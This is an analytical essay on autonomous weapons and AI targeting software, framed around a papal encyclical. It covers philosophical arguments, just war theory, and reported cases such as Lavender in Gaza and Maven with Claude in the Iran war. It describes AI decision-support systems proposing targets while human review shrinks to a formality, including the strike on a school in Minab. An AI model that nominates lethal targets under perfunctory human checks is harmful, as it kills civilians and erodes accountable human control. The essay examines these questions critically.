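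This argument applies better to soldiers who commit crimes than to soldiers who make mistakes. Danaher's soldier is trying to do right but misreads the scene. His commander also knows the error rate, so a commander who sends him is planning for 20 deaths in the same sense that one who launches the machine is planning for five.

Simpson and Müller (2015) try to show in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that one can also prefer the machine without simply adding up deaths. In their example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves the risk for everyone, which lowers the expected deaths to 20. Another reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. This lowers the expected deaths to 11, one in the large group and ten in the small one. Yet the million have a fair complaint,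 because the government has raised their risk fivefold for other people's benefit.

An army that replaces its soldiers with machines might be doing the same thing, by moving risk from its own troops to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer that this depends on whether the civilians' own risk rises or falls. They require that civilians face a lower risk of unjust death from an army with autonomous weapons than from an all-human army, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. If both conditions are met, the civilians are like villagers below a new dam. The dam could burst, but they are still less likely to drown than when the river flooded every few years.

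In Danaher's example, r1 is 20% and r2 is 5%, so the machine meets the first condition. It would fail the second if a 3% model were feasible. Simpson and Müller's slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", though they accept that other objections could make the weapons wrong overall.

Their comparison takes the war for granted. Sparrow makes a related point about villagers who say they would rather face robots than soldiers. An invader who offers them that choice is threatening them with something worse if they refuse the robots, so their agreement is hardly free and does not justify the invasion. They would still be right to prefer the robots, which is the argument for autonomy that its opponents find hardest to answer.

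The encyclical's rule forbids sending the machine on these terms, however many lives that would save. Leo could point to a third option that would reduce the deaths, in which the soldier chooses the target and the machine can object. If the machine caught 19 of the soldier's 20 errors, one civilian would die instead of five. That is optimistic, because the same smoke or disguise may fool both of them, but comparing a soldier alone with a machine alone leaves out the most obvious alternative. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, argues more generally that there is little reason to think fully autonomous weapons will be more precise than systems that need a person's approval.

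The combination fails when an attack comes too fast for a person to follow, or when an enemy has jammed the radio link. In those cases the choice may really be between 20 deaths and five, and Leo needs an argument strong enough to justify 15 additional deaths.

### Conscience and the right reasons

The first element in Leo's account of moral judgment is conscience. Its closest philosophical counterpart comes from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015). *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* offers two objections to autonomous weapons, meant to hold however good the engineering becomes and not to condemn driverless cars equally.

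One argument is that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, would sometimes strike us as wrong when applied mechanically. On this view, if robots can only follow a code, they cannot exercise moral judgment.

In 2015, Philosophical Disquisitions challenged the premise that programmers must write out the principles a machine follows. A machine learning system can instead infer patterns from many examples. This technique was promising then, and the leading AI systems now use it. The impossibility of writing a complete rulebook therefore no longer shows that these systems lack moral judgment, though machine learning does not prove that they have it.

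The other objection applies even to a machine that always does what a good soldier would do, because the machine would not be acting for the right reasons. A soldier who enlisted because he hates the enemy's race might kill only lawful targets and obey every order, but most people would be uneasy about an army that made a policy of recruiting such men. Christian writers on war since Augustine have cared about the soldier's intention as well as his conduct. On this view, a machine cannot have a right intention, because acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness.

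Two of the three philosophers later conceded that this "cuts both ways". In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that a machine unable to act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from hatred, a concern with motives would favour replacing them with machines. A simpler reply is that nobody expects a bullet to have good intentions. The officer who launches the weapon has reasons, and those may be the ones that matter.

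A defender can answer that the officer's reasons concern the mission and not the man who dies, whom the officer has never considered. But the same is true of an artillery barrage, so the argument counts against either much of accepted warfare or less of autonomous warfare than it first seemed to. Perfect accuracy would not remove the objection, which is not about errors. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat it as a strong reason that other considerations can outweigh, and 15 lives in every 100 attacks is the kind of consideration they have in mind. Their argument therefore does not show that a machine should never decide to kill.

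Conscience is useful in practice because it can lead a person to refuse an order. Arkin mentions a wartime US Army study of 400 men in which only 15% had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since disputed the figures. Arkin counts such reluctance among the failings of soldiers, but someone who shares Leo's view might welcome it. Machines ordered to fire on a crowd will not hesitate unless their makers have programmed them to, and the government giving the order may also be paying the makers. More accurate weapons would not remove this concern, because it is about who chooses the targets.

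### Human dignity

Leo's third element, recognition of the other as a person, leads to the argument from dignity. Roughly, the argument is that nobody, not even a lawful target, should be killed by a process in which no one has considered whether that person should die. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, brought the argument to governments in a 2013 report that called for a moratorium. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had argued from human rights a year earlier.

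Sparrow makes the most careful version of the argument and openly acknowledges where it fails. He starts from Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that whatever we do to another person intentionally must be aimed at him "as a subject". On this view, even enemies in battle have a relationship in which each can see the other as a human being who has made himself liable to attack. If a robot decides, that relationship is missing, and in an important sense nobody has decided whether the target should live.

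But this argument applies only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is only a means an officer uses to kill, the relationship is between the officer and the target, and it is no less personal than in other accepted forms of war. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is inside. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. MacIntosh, who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, classes them as "fire-and-forget" weapons, which groups them with these existing weapons.

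Leo can't easily reject that reply, because on 30 October he insisted that machines are tools. If an autonomous weapon is a tool, then the officer who uses it does the killing.

Sparrow therefore falls back on the argument that the choice of weapon can express contempt. Mutilating a dead soldier's body is a war crime because it shows contempt, even though the soldier feels no pain. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin, and that surveys showing public hostility to the idea are evidence that many people see it that way. He admits that this argument depends partly on convention and is weaker than opponents of the weapons would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty.

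Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change, as people disliked supermarket self-checkout machines and then got used to them. Artillery is a closer parallel, since hardly anyone still holds the chivalric view that it is disrespectful. Skerker and colleagues add that weapons already regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. Using a machine that spared more civilians might even show them greater respect.

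Sparrow can reply that the duty to respect an enemy is not a convention, even if people's ideas of what shows respect are. More accurate machines would not weaken his argument, but it might weaken if people got used to machines that kill. What people find shameful depends partly on what those they trust keep calling shameful, so Leo's condemnation may help preserve the attitude Sparrow's argument relies on, though it could not make a machine less accurate or a commander more responsible.

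Skerker and colleagues offer a different argument, based on a traditional view that soldiers on both sides have accepted an implicit bargain. Each gives up the right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack. They argue that soldiers give up this right only to other agents who can understand the value of a life. In their view, an officer cannot pass his permission to a machine, because a machine cannot bear the duties that go with it. Using the machine therefore breaks the bargain and wrongs the enemy soldier, even if the shot is perfect.

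This explains why killing a fighter by machine might be wrong when killing him by hand is not. It is less clear why soldiers would have limited the bargain in this way. The authors say they want to explain a common aversion more than to convince sceptics. The bargain also explains little about killing civilians, who never gave up any right, and it fits conscripts awkwardly because they did not volunteer.

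### Who answers for the dead

Leo's remaining element is personal responsibility. In a 2007 article, Sparrow described an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signaled that they want to surrender. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge, which raises the question of whom a court should try for the machine's attack.

Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone. The designers built a system to learn and adapt, so they could neither predict nor control what it did. The commander ordered a lawful mission and is no more to blame than if a subordinate had disobeyed. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it is meaningless. If it could suffer and choose as a person does, it might be responsible, but then sending it to die in place of a soldier would bring no moral gain. Since a just war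 requires that someone answer for wrongful deaths, Sparrow concludes that armies may not use weapons that leave nobody responsible for them.

Simpson and Müller answer with the example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them kill. The children were not fully responsible, but Kony and the adults who armed them were. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. A commander who deploys a weapon whose actions he cannot predict is likewise responsible for choosing to deploy it.

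This seems right, and it fits Leo's view of machines as tools better than Sparrow's argument does. If the weapon is only a tool, people remain responsible for what it does. Leo's remarks on legal personhood suggest he worries that people will behave as though they weren't, which is a real danger even if there is no philosophical gap in responsibility.

Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap. An engineer who builds a bridge to the proper standard is not to blame if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it. Similarly, regulators might set a tolerance level for an autonomous weapon, the degree of reliability that morality requires. If that level allowed one civilian death for every 100 fighters attacked, and everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that death. The army might still owe the family compensation, and a law could make someone liable regardless of blame.

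How much this bothers people may depend on whether they see a wrongful death in war as more like a murder or more like a bridge collapse, where the builder was not trying to kill anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests making machines answerable instead, by designing military robots that can interpret and respond to human blame. That might improve the next mission, but a family seeking justice is unlikely to accept a software correction in place of a trial.

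Of the arguments tied to Leo's three elements, the one about accountability weakens most as machines improve. Skerker and colleagues note that if a weapon never made mistakes, it would be hard to see why it mattered that nobody could be held accountable for them. In Danaher's example, the accountability problem shrinks from 20 deaths to five, but it is as serious as before for those five.

### Easier wars

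Tomasi's old worry is that weapons which spare a country's own soldiers make its leaders more willing to fight. This is a prediction about what governments will do, so it is a different kind of argument from the three elements of moral judgment and is not among them.

Sparrow finds this argument persuasive but not specific to autonomous weapons. Any robotic weapon, including a drone piloted from Nevada, gives leaders less reason to fear pictures of coffins coming home. If the argument justifies banning autonomous weapons, it seems to justify banning piloted drones too, which the Vatican has criticised but has not asked states to prohibit as a class. A defender can plausibly reply that autonomy makes the problem worse, because a government short of trained pilots could still launch thousands of machines, but this is a difference of degree.

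*A case for "killer robots"* (2023) takes the opposite view, that military AI may favour peace in the long run. Neither side has much direct evidence, because few wars so far could test either view. Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's argument about responsibility but call this objection "serious".

This argument is the only one of the four that greater accuracy could strengthen, since a war expected to kill few civilians is easier to defend in a parliament. If a machine killed five civilians in an attack where a soldier would kill 20, but governments then launched more than four times as many attacks, more civilians would die overall. Arkin's case depends on the number of attacks staying reasonably steady, which better targeting doesn't guarantee.

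### Is just war theory "outdated"?

Much of this debate uses the vocabulary of just war theory, which Leo seems to discard a few paragraphs earlier in the same encyclical. The theory is a moral tradition going back to Augustine. One part covers when a state may go to war, and requires, among other things, a just cause, a right intention and the failure of peaceful means. Another covers conduct in war, including the protection of civilians. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* stresses that this moral tradition is not a source of law, though it has influenced the law of war.

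In paragraph 192 Leo writes that the theory "is now outdated" and that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He says this is "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He recommends dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness in place of the theory.

Phil Lawler (2026), in *No, the just-war tradition is not ‘outdated’*, says that Francis made the same claim before Leo, and quotes Pius XII, who was not a pacifist, as saying in 1948 that the theory of war as a suitable means of solving international conflicts was "out of date". Pius's claim was narrower than Leo's wording suggests, because one can reject war as a way of settling disputes and still keep the criteria for judging a country that has to defend itself. Winright (2024), in *Catholic Social Teaching on War and Peace*, describes a more recent influence, a Vatican conference where Catholic thinkers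 and activists asked the Church to "move just war thinking out of the way" and concentrate on nonviolence.

The political context made the sentence more provocative. According to the Jesuit magazine America, the US vice president, JD Vance, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had both invoked just war theory in response to the Pope's remarks on war. Given that exchange, Leo might understandably think governments had come to use the theory when it suited them.

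Catholics disagree about how much of just war theory Leo meant to reject. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war* reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, told reporters after the presentation that "one cannot talk about just war", though, like Leo, he upheld the right to self-defence. Pearls and Irritations' *The Catholic Church removes 'just' from the theory of war* welcomed the change as "not a rupture but maturation". National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* took the passage to mean that the theory needs re-examining.

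Lawler, who generally admired the encyclical, was dismayed. Word on Fire complained that neither Leo nor Francis had engaged with the long scholarly debate. It also asked where the rigorous ethical constraints required of AI in war would come from if the theory that used to supply them is outdated.

One answer is that Leo is still using the old just war criteria. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* argues that the encyclical applies them to new military technology, and names the Catholic philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser as agreeing. The exception for self-defence supports this reading because, as National Catholic Register's *From Augustine to Auschwitz* points out, self-defence is a key component of just war theory. To decide whether a war counts as defence "in the strictest sense", someone must ask who attacked whom, whether talks could still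 succeed and whether the response is proportionate, which are all questions from that theory. Leo's complaint that people have misused the theory is fair, but he keeps the right to self-defence even though people misuse that too.

The ban on delegation does not depend on how this dispute ends. Its premises concern who or what makes a lethal decision, and they hold equally for a just war, an unjust war and a police raid. Pacifists and supporters of just war theory can both accept them. Tomasi made the same demand in 2014 without calling just war theory outdated.

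The philosophers' versions are more vulnerable to paragraph 192 because they draw on the just war tradition. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take from it the importance of right intention, Sparrow builds on its rules about conduct, and the soldiers' bargain in Skerker and colleagues is one of its doctrines. A Catholic who read paragraph 192 as literally as possible would have to find other grounds for those arguments or rely on the encyclical's own.

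Both passages apply to self-defence. A country under attack might be able to protect its people only with a weapon that selects and kills the attackers faster than any person could approve. Leo's exception preserves the country's right to defend itself, but his rule in paragraph 198 contains no exception that would allow the weapon. He can reply that the right to self-defence has never included a right to use every weapon, and that a country fighting for its survival still may not use poison gas. This is a good reply, and it comes from just war theory, which has always judged the conduct of a war separately from its cause.

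## Which weapons and targeting systems would the demand rule out?

Armies already use weapons that fire faster than a person could approve the shot. Most of them shoot at incoming missiles, and nothing Leo has said clearly forbids that. His wording does forbid a drone that finds and kills people on its own, though the evidence that anyone has died this way is thin. Much more of the reported harm involves software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Leo's rule on human oversight applies to that software, but the ban he asked states to work toward would not.

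The English version of Leo's encyclical forbids delegating lethal force and, in the same sentence, requires "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as Human Rights Watch quotes it. The English version of the October address lacks the stronger word "control". Leo's rule and his request to states give different results when applied to the main kinds of system now in use.

| System | What the machine does | What the person does | Leo's rule | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
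|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects | Switches it on, sets limits, can stop it | Allows it | Probably would not apply |
| Loitering munition hunting radars | Finds a radar signal and dives on it | Chooses the area and time | Unclear, but probably forbids it | Depends on the definition |
| Drone hunting people | Finds someone who fits a description and attacks | Chooses the area and description | Forbids it | Would apply |
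| Drone finishing a pilot's attack | Follows a target the pilot has marked | Picks the target | Allows it | Probably would not apply |
| Software that nominates targets | Ranks people or places | Approves each strike | Forbids it if approval is a formality | Would not apply |

### Missile defence

The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy and others mount on warships, is one of the most automatic weapons in service. Its radar detects an approaching object, and a computer compares the object's speed and course with preset limits. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without waiting for human approval. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and can stop the firing. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about six seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each burst would often be too late.

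Francis's sentence about machines taking human life does not apply to a gun that automatically shoots down missiles, because a missile is not a human being. Leo's rule covers the use of force in general, but a crew that sets the gun's limits and can switch it off has a fair amount of control over what it does. The USCCB describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that find and kill people or destroy infrastructure, and an incoming rocket is neither a person nor infrastructure. This makes the rule easier for a country under attack to accept, since the defences that most need to be fast usually fire at objects. An automatic gun that shot anyone who crossed a border would be just as defensive, but Leo's wording would forbid it.

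Aircraft are a harder case because they can look like missiles on radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew made the final decision, but they had only about a minute and relied on the wrong classification. They fired, killing both men on board. Leo's requirement of "informed" oversight would seem to forbid crews from relying only on the software's classification when firing at anything that might carry people.

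### Weapons that circle and search

The circling armed aircraft in the earlier example is a loitering munition. Many of these weapons send video to an operator who picks the target. Others attack by themselves, including the Israeli-made Harpy, which armies have used against air defences since the 1990s. Its crew chooses a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The Harpy then flies there and dives on the source when it detects a matching signal.

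The Harpy selects a radar rather than a person, so a government could argue that Francis's sentence doesn't apply. But whoever launches a Harpy knows that the explosion may kill the people operating the radar. The encyclical forbids delegating lethal force whether or not the machine is looking for people, so it probably forbids the Harpy too, although a treaty that banned only weapons aimed at people might allow it.

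These weapons can also do harm without misidentifying anything. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) reports General Anil Chauhan's account of an incident during Operation Sindoor, India's 2025 military campaign against Pakistan. Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said India had not meant to hit the Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but that a munition searching for radars near the city of Sargodha may have run out of fuel and crashed there. If he is right, neither a person nor the software chose that target, but Pakistan could still have mistaken the crash for an attack on its nuclear forces. His account is a reconstruction and may be wrong.

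The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones or lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down the convoys and soldiers. It also said that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

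The panel did not say that a robot had killed people autonomously, although many newspapers reported this as the first time that had happened. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and its use of "or" leaves open whether piloted drones carried out the attacks. It described how the weapons were programmed but gave no evidence that a particular drone had picked its own target. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

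If the panel was right about how the operators used the drone, both popes' wording forbids that use, and so would almost any ban. Such attacks are hard to confirm, because wreckage can show which model exploded but usually not whether a person was steering it, and a drone with no data link sends back no video. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

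Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross, seem to think that machines have not yet crossed this line. In their August statement, quoted by Silverman, they wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously. The Libya report had come out five years earlier, but they evidently did not regard its account of the Kargu-2 as proof that this had already happened.

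### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack

Ukrainian and Russian pilots fly small explosive drones by video link, and each side jams the other's radio signals. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is low and far from its pilot, so many drones used to miss in the last few hundred metres. Engineers responded with software that takes over the end of the flight:

1. The pilot flies toward the front, finds a vehicle on the video and marks it.
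2. The software compares each new video frame with the last to keep track of the marked shape.
3. If the radio link fails, the software steers toward that shape until the drone hits it.

Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war in Ukraine for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that once needed eight or nine drones to destroy a vehicle might now need one or two, an advantage that neither Ukraine nor Russia will easily give up.

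Leo's rule appears to allow this arrangement because a person looked at that vehicle and decided to attack it. The pilot can no longer call off the attack, though. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly the last 500 metres, and in that time a soldier could climb out to surrender or a family car could pull alongside. But an artillery shell can be in the air for longer than that, and nobody can recall it either.

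The answer changes if the software loses the vehicle behind some trees and locks onto a similar one beyond them. The machine has then selected a new target, and the pilot may never find out. Small changes to the software could let the drone do this by design, searching for a target on arrival when the pilot hasn't marked one. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and that Ukrainian forces had used it on a small scale to attack without human oversight. The claim comes from the manufacturer, and the targets it listed were equipment, not individual soldiers. But a drone that works as Saker described is a fully autonomous weapon, and its attacks on tanks could kill their crews.

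An inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether it only follows a target or also searches for one, since both kinds may have the same camera, processor and explosive.

### Lavender and the lists of people in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the most detailed account of decision-support software in war, in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him about a program called Lavender.

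According to the sources, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it could become a target. At one point early in the war, the list had as many as 37,000 names. An officer checked each name, other software signalled when the person had gone home, and the air force bombed the house. Two of the sources said the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant.

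According to the account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, after which the army approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there. Abraham's sources said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Most of these people would be men, so a 20-second check that the target was male would have caught very few of the mistakes.

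The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently under the law and its own rules. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published the sample, so outsiders cannot check the 10% figure or learn how strictly the staff defined a militant. But the six officers described the practice in consistent detail, and the military's reply that people review every target does not contradict them, because the dispute is over how thorough that review was.

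If the officers' account is accurate, Leo's rule forbids what the army did, because a 20-second check is not effective and an officer who learns only that the target is male is not informed. Francis's sentence may also apply, because Lavender was "choosing" people to kill in his technical sense of the word. If the military's account is accurate, a trained analyst decides after a real examination, and neither pope's wording forbids that. On either account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it never fires at anyone.

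### Maven and the war on Iran

The US military used decision-support software on a larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven, built by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where officers can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

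US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The first day's strikes averaged about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many teams worked at once and had probably prepared some of the strikes beforehand. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

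Accounts differ on what the language models inside Maven did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was built into the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Oman Observer, says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The distinction matters if an officer studies each point of interest before treating it as a target, but much less if the officer has only a minute to do so. The Pentagon also used Elon Musk's Grok in Maven for operations against Iran, according to a US government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

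### The school in Minab

On the war's first morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and a UN mission counted 157 dead. Iranian state media reported 182, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian station KEYT.

Anyone could have found out that the building was a school. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall had separated the two by 2016. A similar analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found new entrances from about the same time and a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website.

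Officials' accounts to reporters are less certain and have changed. In March, people familiar with a preliminary military inquiry said that the United States was responsible, contradicting President Trump, and that the target data was out of date. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's sources also blamed people. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, but the military's systems did not share it with the people choosing targets.

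By September, reports described a larger role for AI. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, attributed the strike to old intelligence, reliance on AI, a rushed process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The March and September accounts can both be right. The error may have begun with a record that nobody had updated, and Maven may then have passed it to officers who had little time to question it.

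The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If the record was wrong before Maven received it, Palantir could be right in a narrow sense even if Maven recommended the site. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was giving his opinion rather than reporting a finding.

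The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation into the Minab school strike. Investigators sent them to Central Command, which ran the war, in April, and an official told CNN that the report had since been delayed by the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that defence secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold the report until at least 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that it was still unreleased. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target, and the public still has no official answer.

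Minab is therefore weaker evidence against AI than many headlines suggested. Officers using paper maps and the same old record might have bombed the school too, and Semafor notes that they would have had little reason to doubt it was a military site. Comparing old and new satellite images could have exposed the mistake, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison. The evidence against speed is stronger. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

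Leo's rule rules out the strike whether a person or a machine found the target, because an officer who believes a primary school is a naval base is not informed, however carefully he reads the file. The law of war already required something similar, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Francis's sentence is harder to apply. If a person made the final decision, no machine decided to kill, but Maven may still have made the kind of technical choice Francis had in mind.

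### What a ban would miss

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have changed the rules for the strike on Minab or the bombing that Abraham's sources described, because people approved the attacks in both cases, as far as anyone has shown. Reporters have linked far more deaths to decision-support software than anyone has firmly traced to autonomous weapons. Some of that gap probably exists because it is hard to prove that a drone acted alone, and some of the deaths linked to the software would have happened without it. But even a fully successful treaty on autonomous weapons could leave Maven and Lavender unchanged.

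Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that its purpose is to stop something worse before it becomes common, as the ban on blinding lasers did. But armies could easily get around it. An army with a drone that finds and attacks people by itself could add a screen and a button so that an operator approves each attack after watching a few seconds of video. The drone would no longer officially be an autonomous weapon, but it would still attack almost exactly the same people.

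## When is human control more than a formality?

An operator who watches a few seconds of video and presses a button would satisfy any rule that requires only that a person be involved. Leo asks for more in the Italian text of his October address, which requires control that is *efficace, informato e responsabile* (effective, informed and responsible). Each adjective suggests a test, and the operator could fail all three. The Red Cross, the Pentagon and the government experts in Geneva use other standards, some of which the operator would meet.

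### Effective, informed, responsible

Control is effective if the person can stop the attack. That depends on the radio link, the speed of the weapon, and what happens if the person does nothing. A distracted operator prevents the strike if the drone waits for approval, but allows it if the drone attacks unless someone objects. The operator must also be free to refuse in practice. If a unit has approved all of its software's last 1,000 recommendations, either the software is very good or nobody in the unit feels able to refuse, and an outsider cannot tell which from the approvals alone.

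To be informed, the operator needs to know what the target is, why the software picked it, who else is nearby and how old the information is. Some of this has to come from outside the software. If the screen shows a lorry inside a box labelled "missile launcher", the operator is supposed to check whether that label is right, so the label can't be the evidence that the lorry is a missile launcher.

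"Responsible" could mean conscientious or accountable. The encyclical supports the second meaning. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) lists accountability to a human person, with a clear chain of responsibility, first among the requirements of paragraph 200. An investigator should be able to name the person who answers for a strike, and it should be fair to blame that person.

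The last test depends on the other two because blame has to be fair, so a signature on a strike order is not enough to meet it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system he could barely influence a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This differs from the philosophers' responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame, because here the army blames the wrong person. The campaign Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva experts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

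### "Appropriate" judgment and its rivals

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not fix a level. American diplomats told the Geneva experts in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgment did not require manual control of the weapon; judgment about how, when, where and why to use it could be enough. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate these weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

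This wording dates from 2023 and was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended tighter definitions. A new version could change what American commanders must do, so any comparison with Leo's wording applies only to the 2023 text.

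The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses less on the adjectives used to describe human control than on what a weapon targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

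The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which remain military however they are being used. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but by the time a weapon reaches it, the soldiers may have got off and schoolchildren got on. A commander can apply the ICRC's limit without deciding how much human judgment is appropriate.

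The Geneva experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and is more specific than the American directive about how to achieve it. Under the draft, states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

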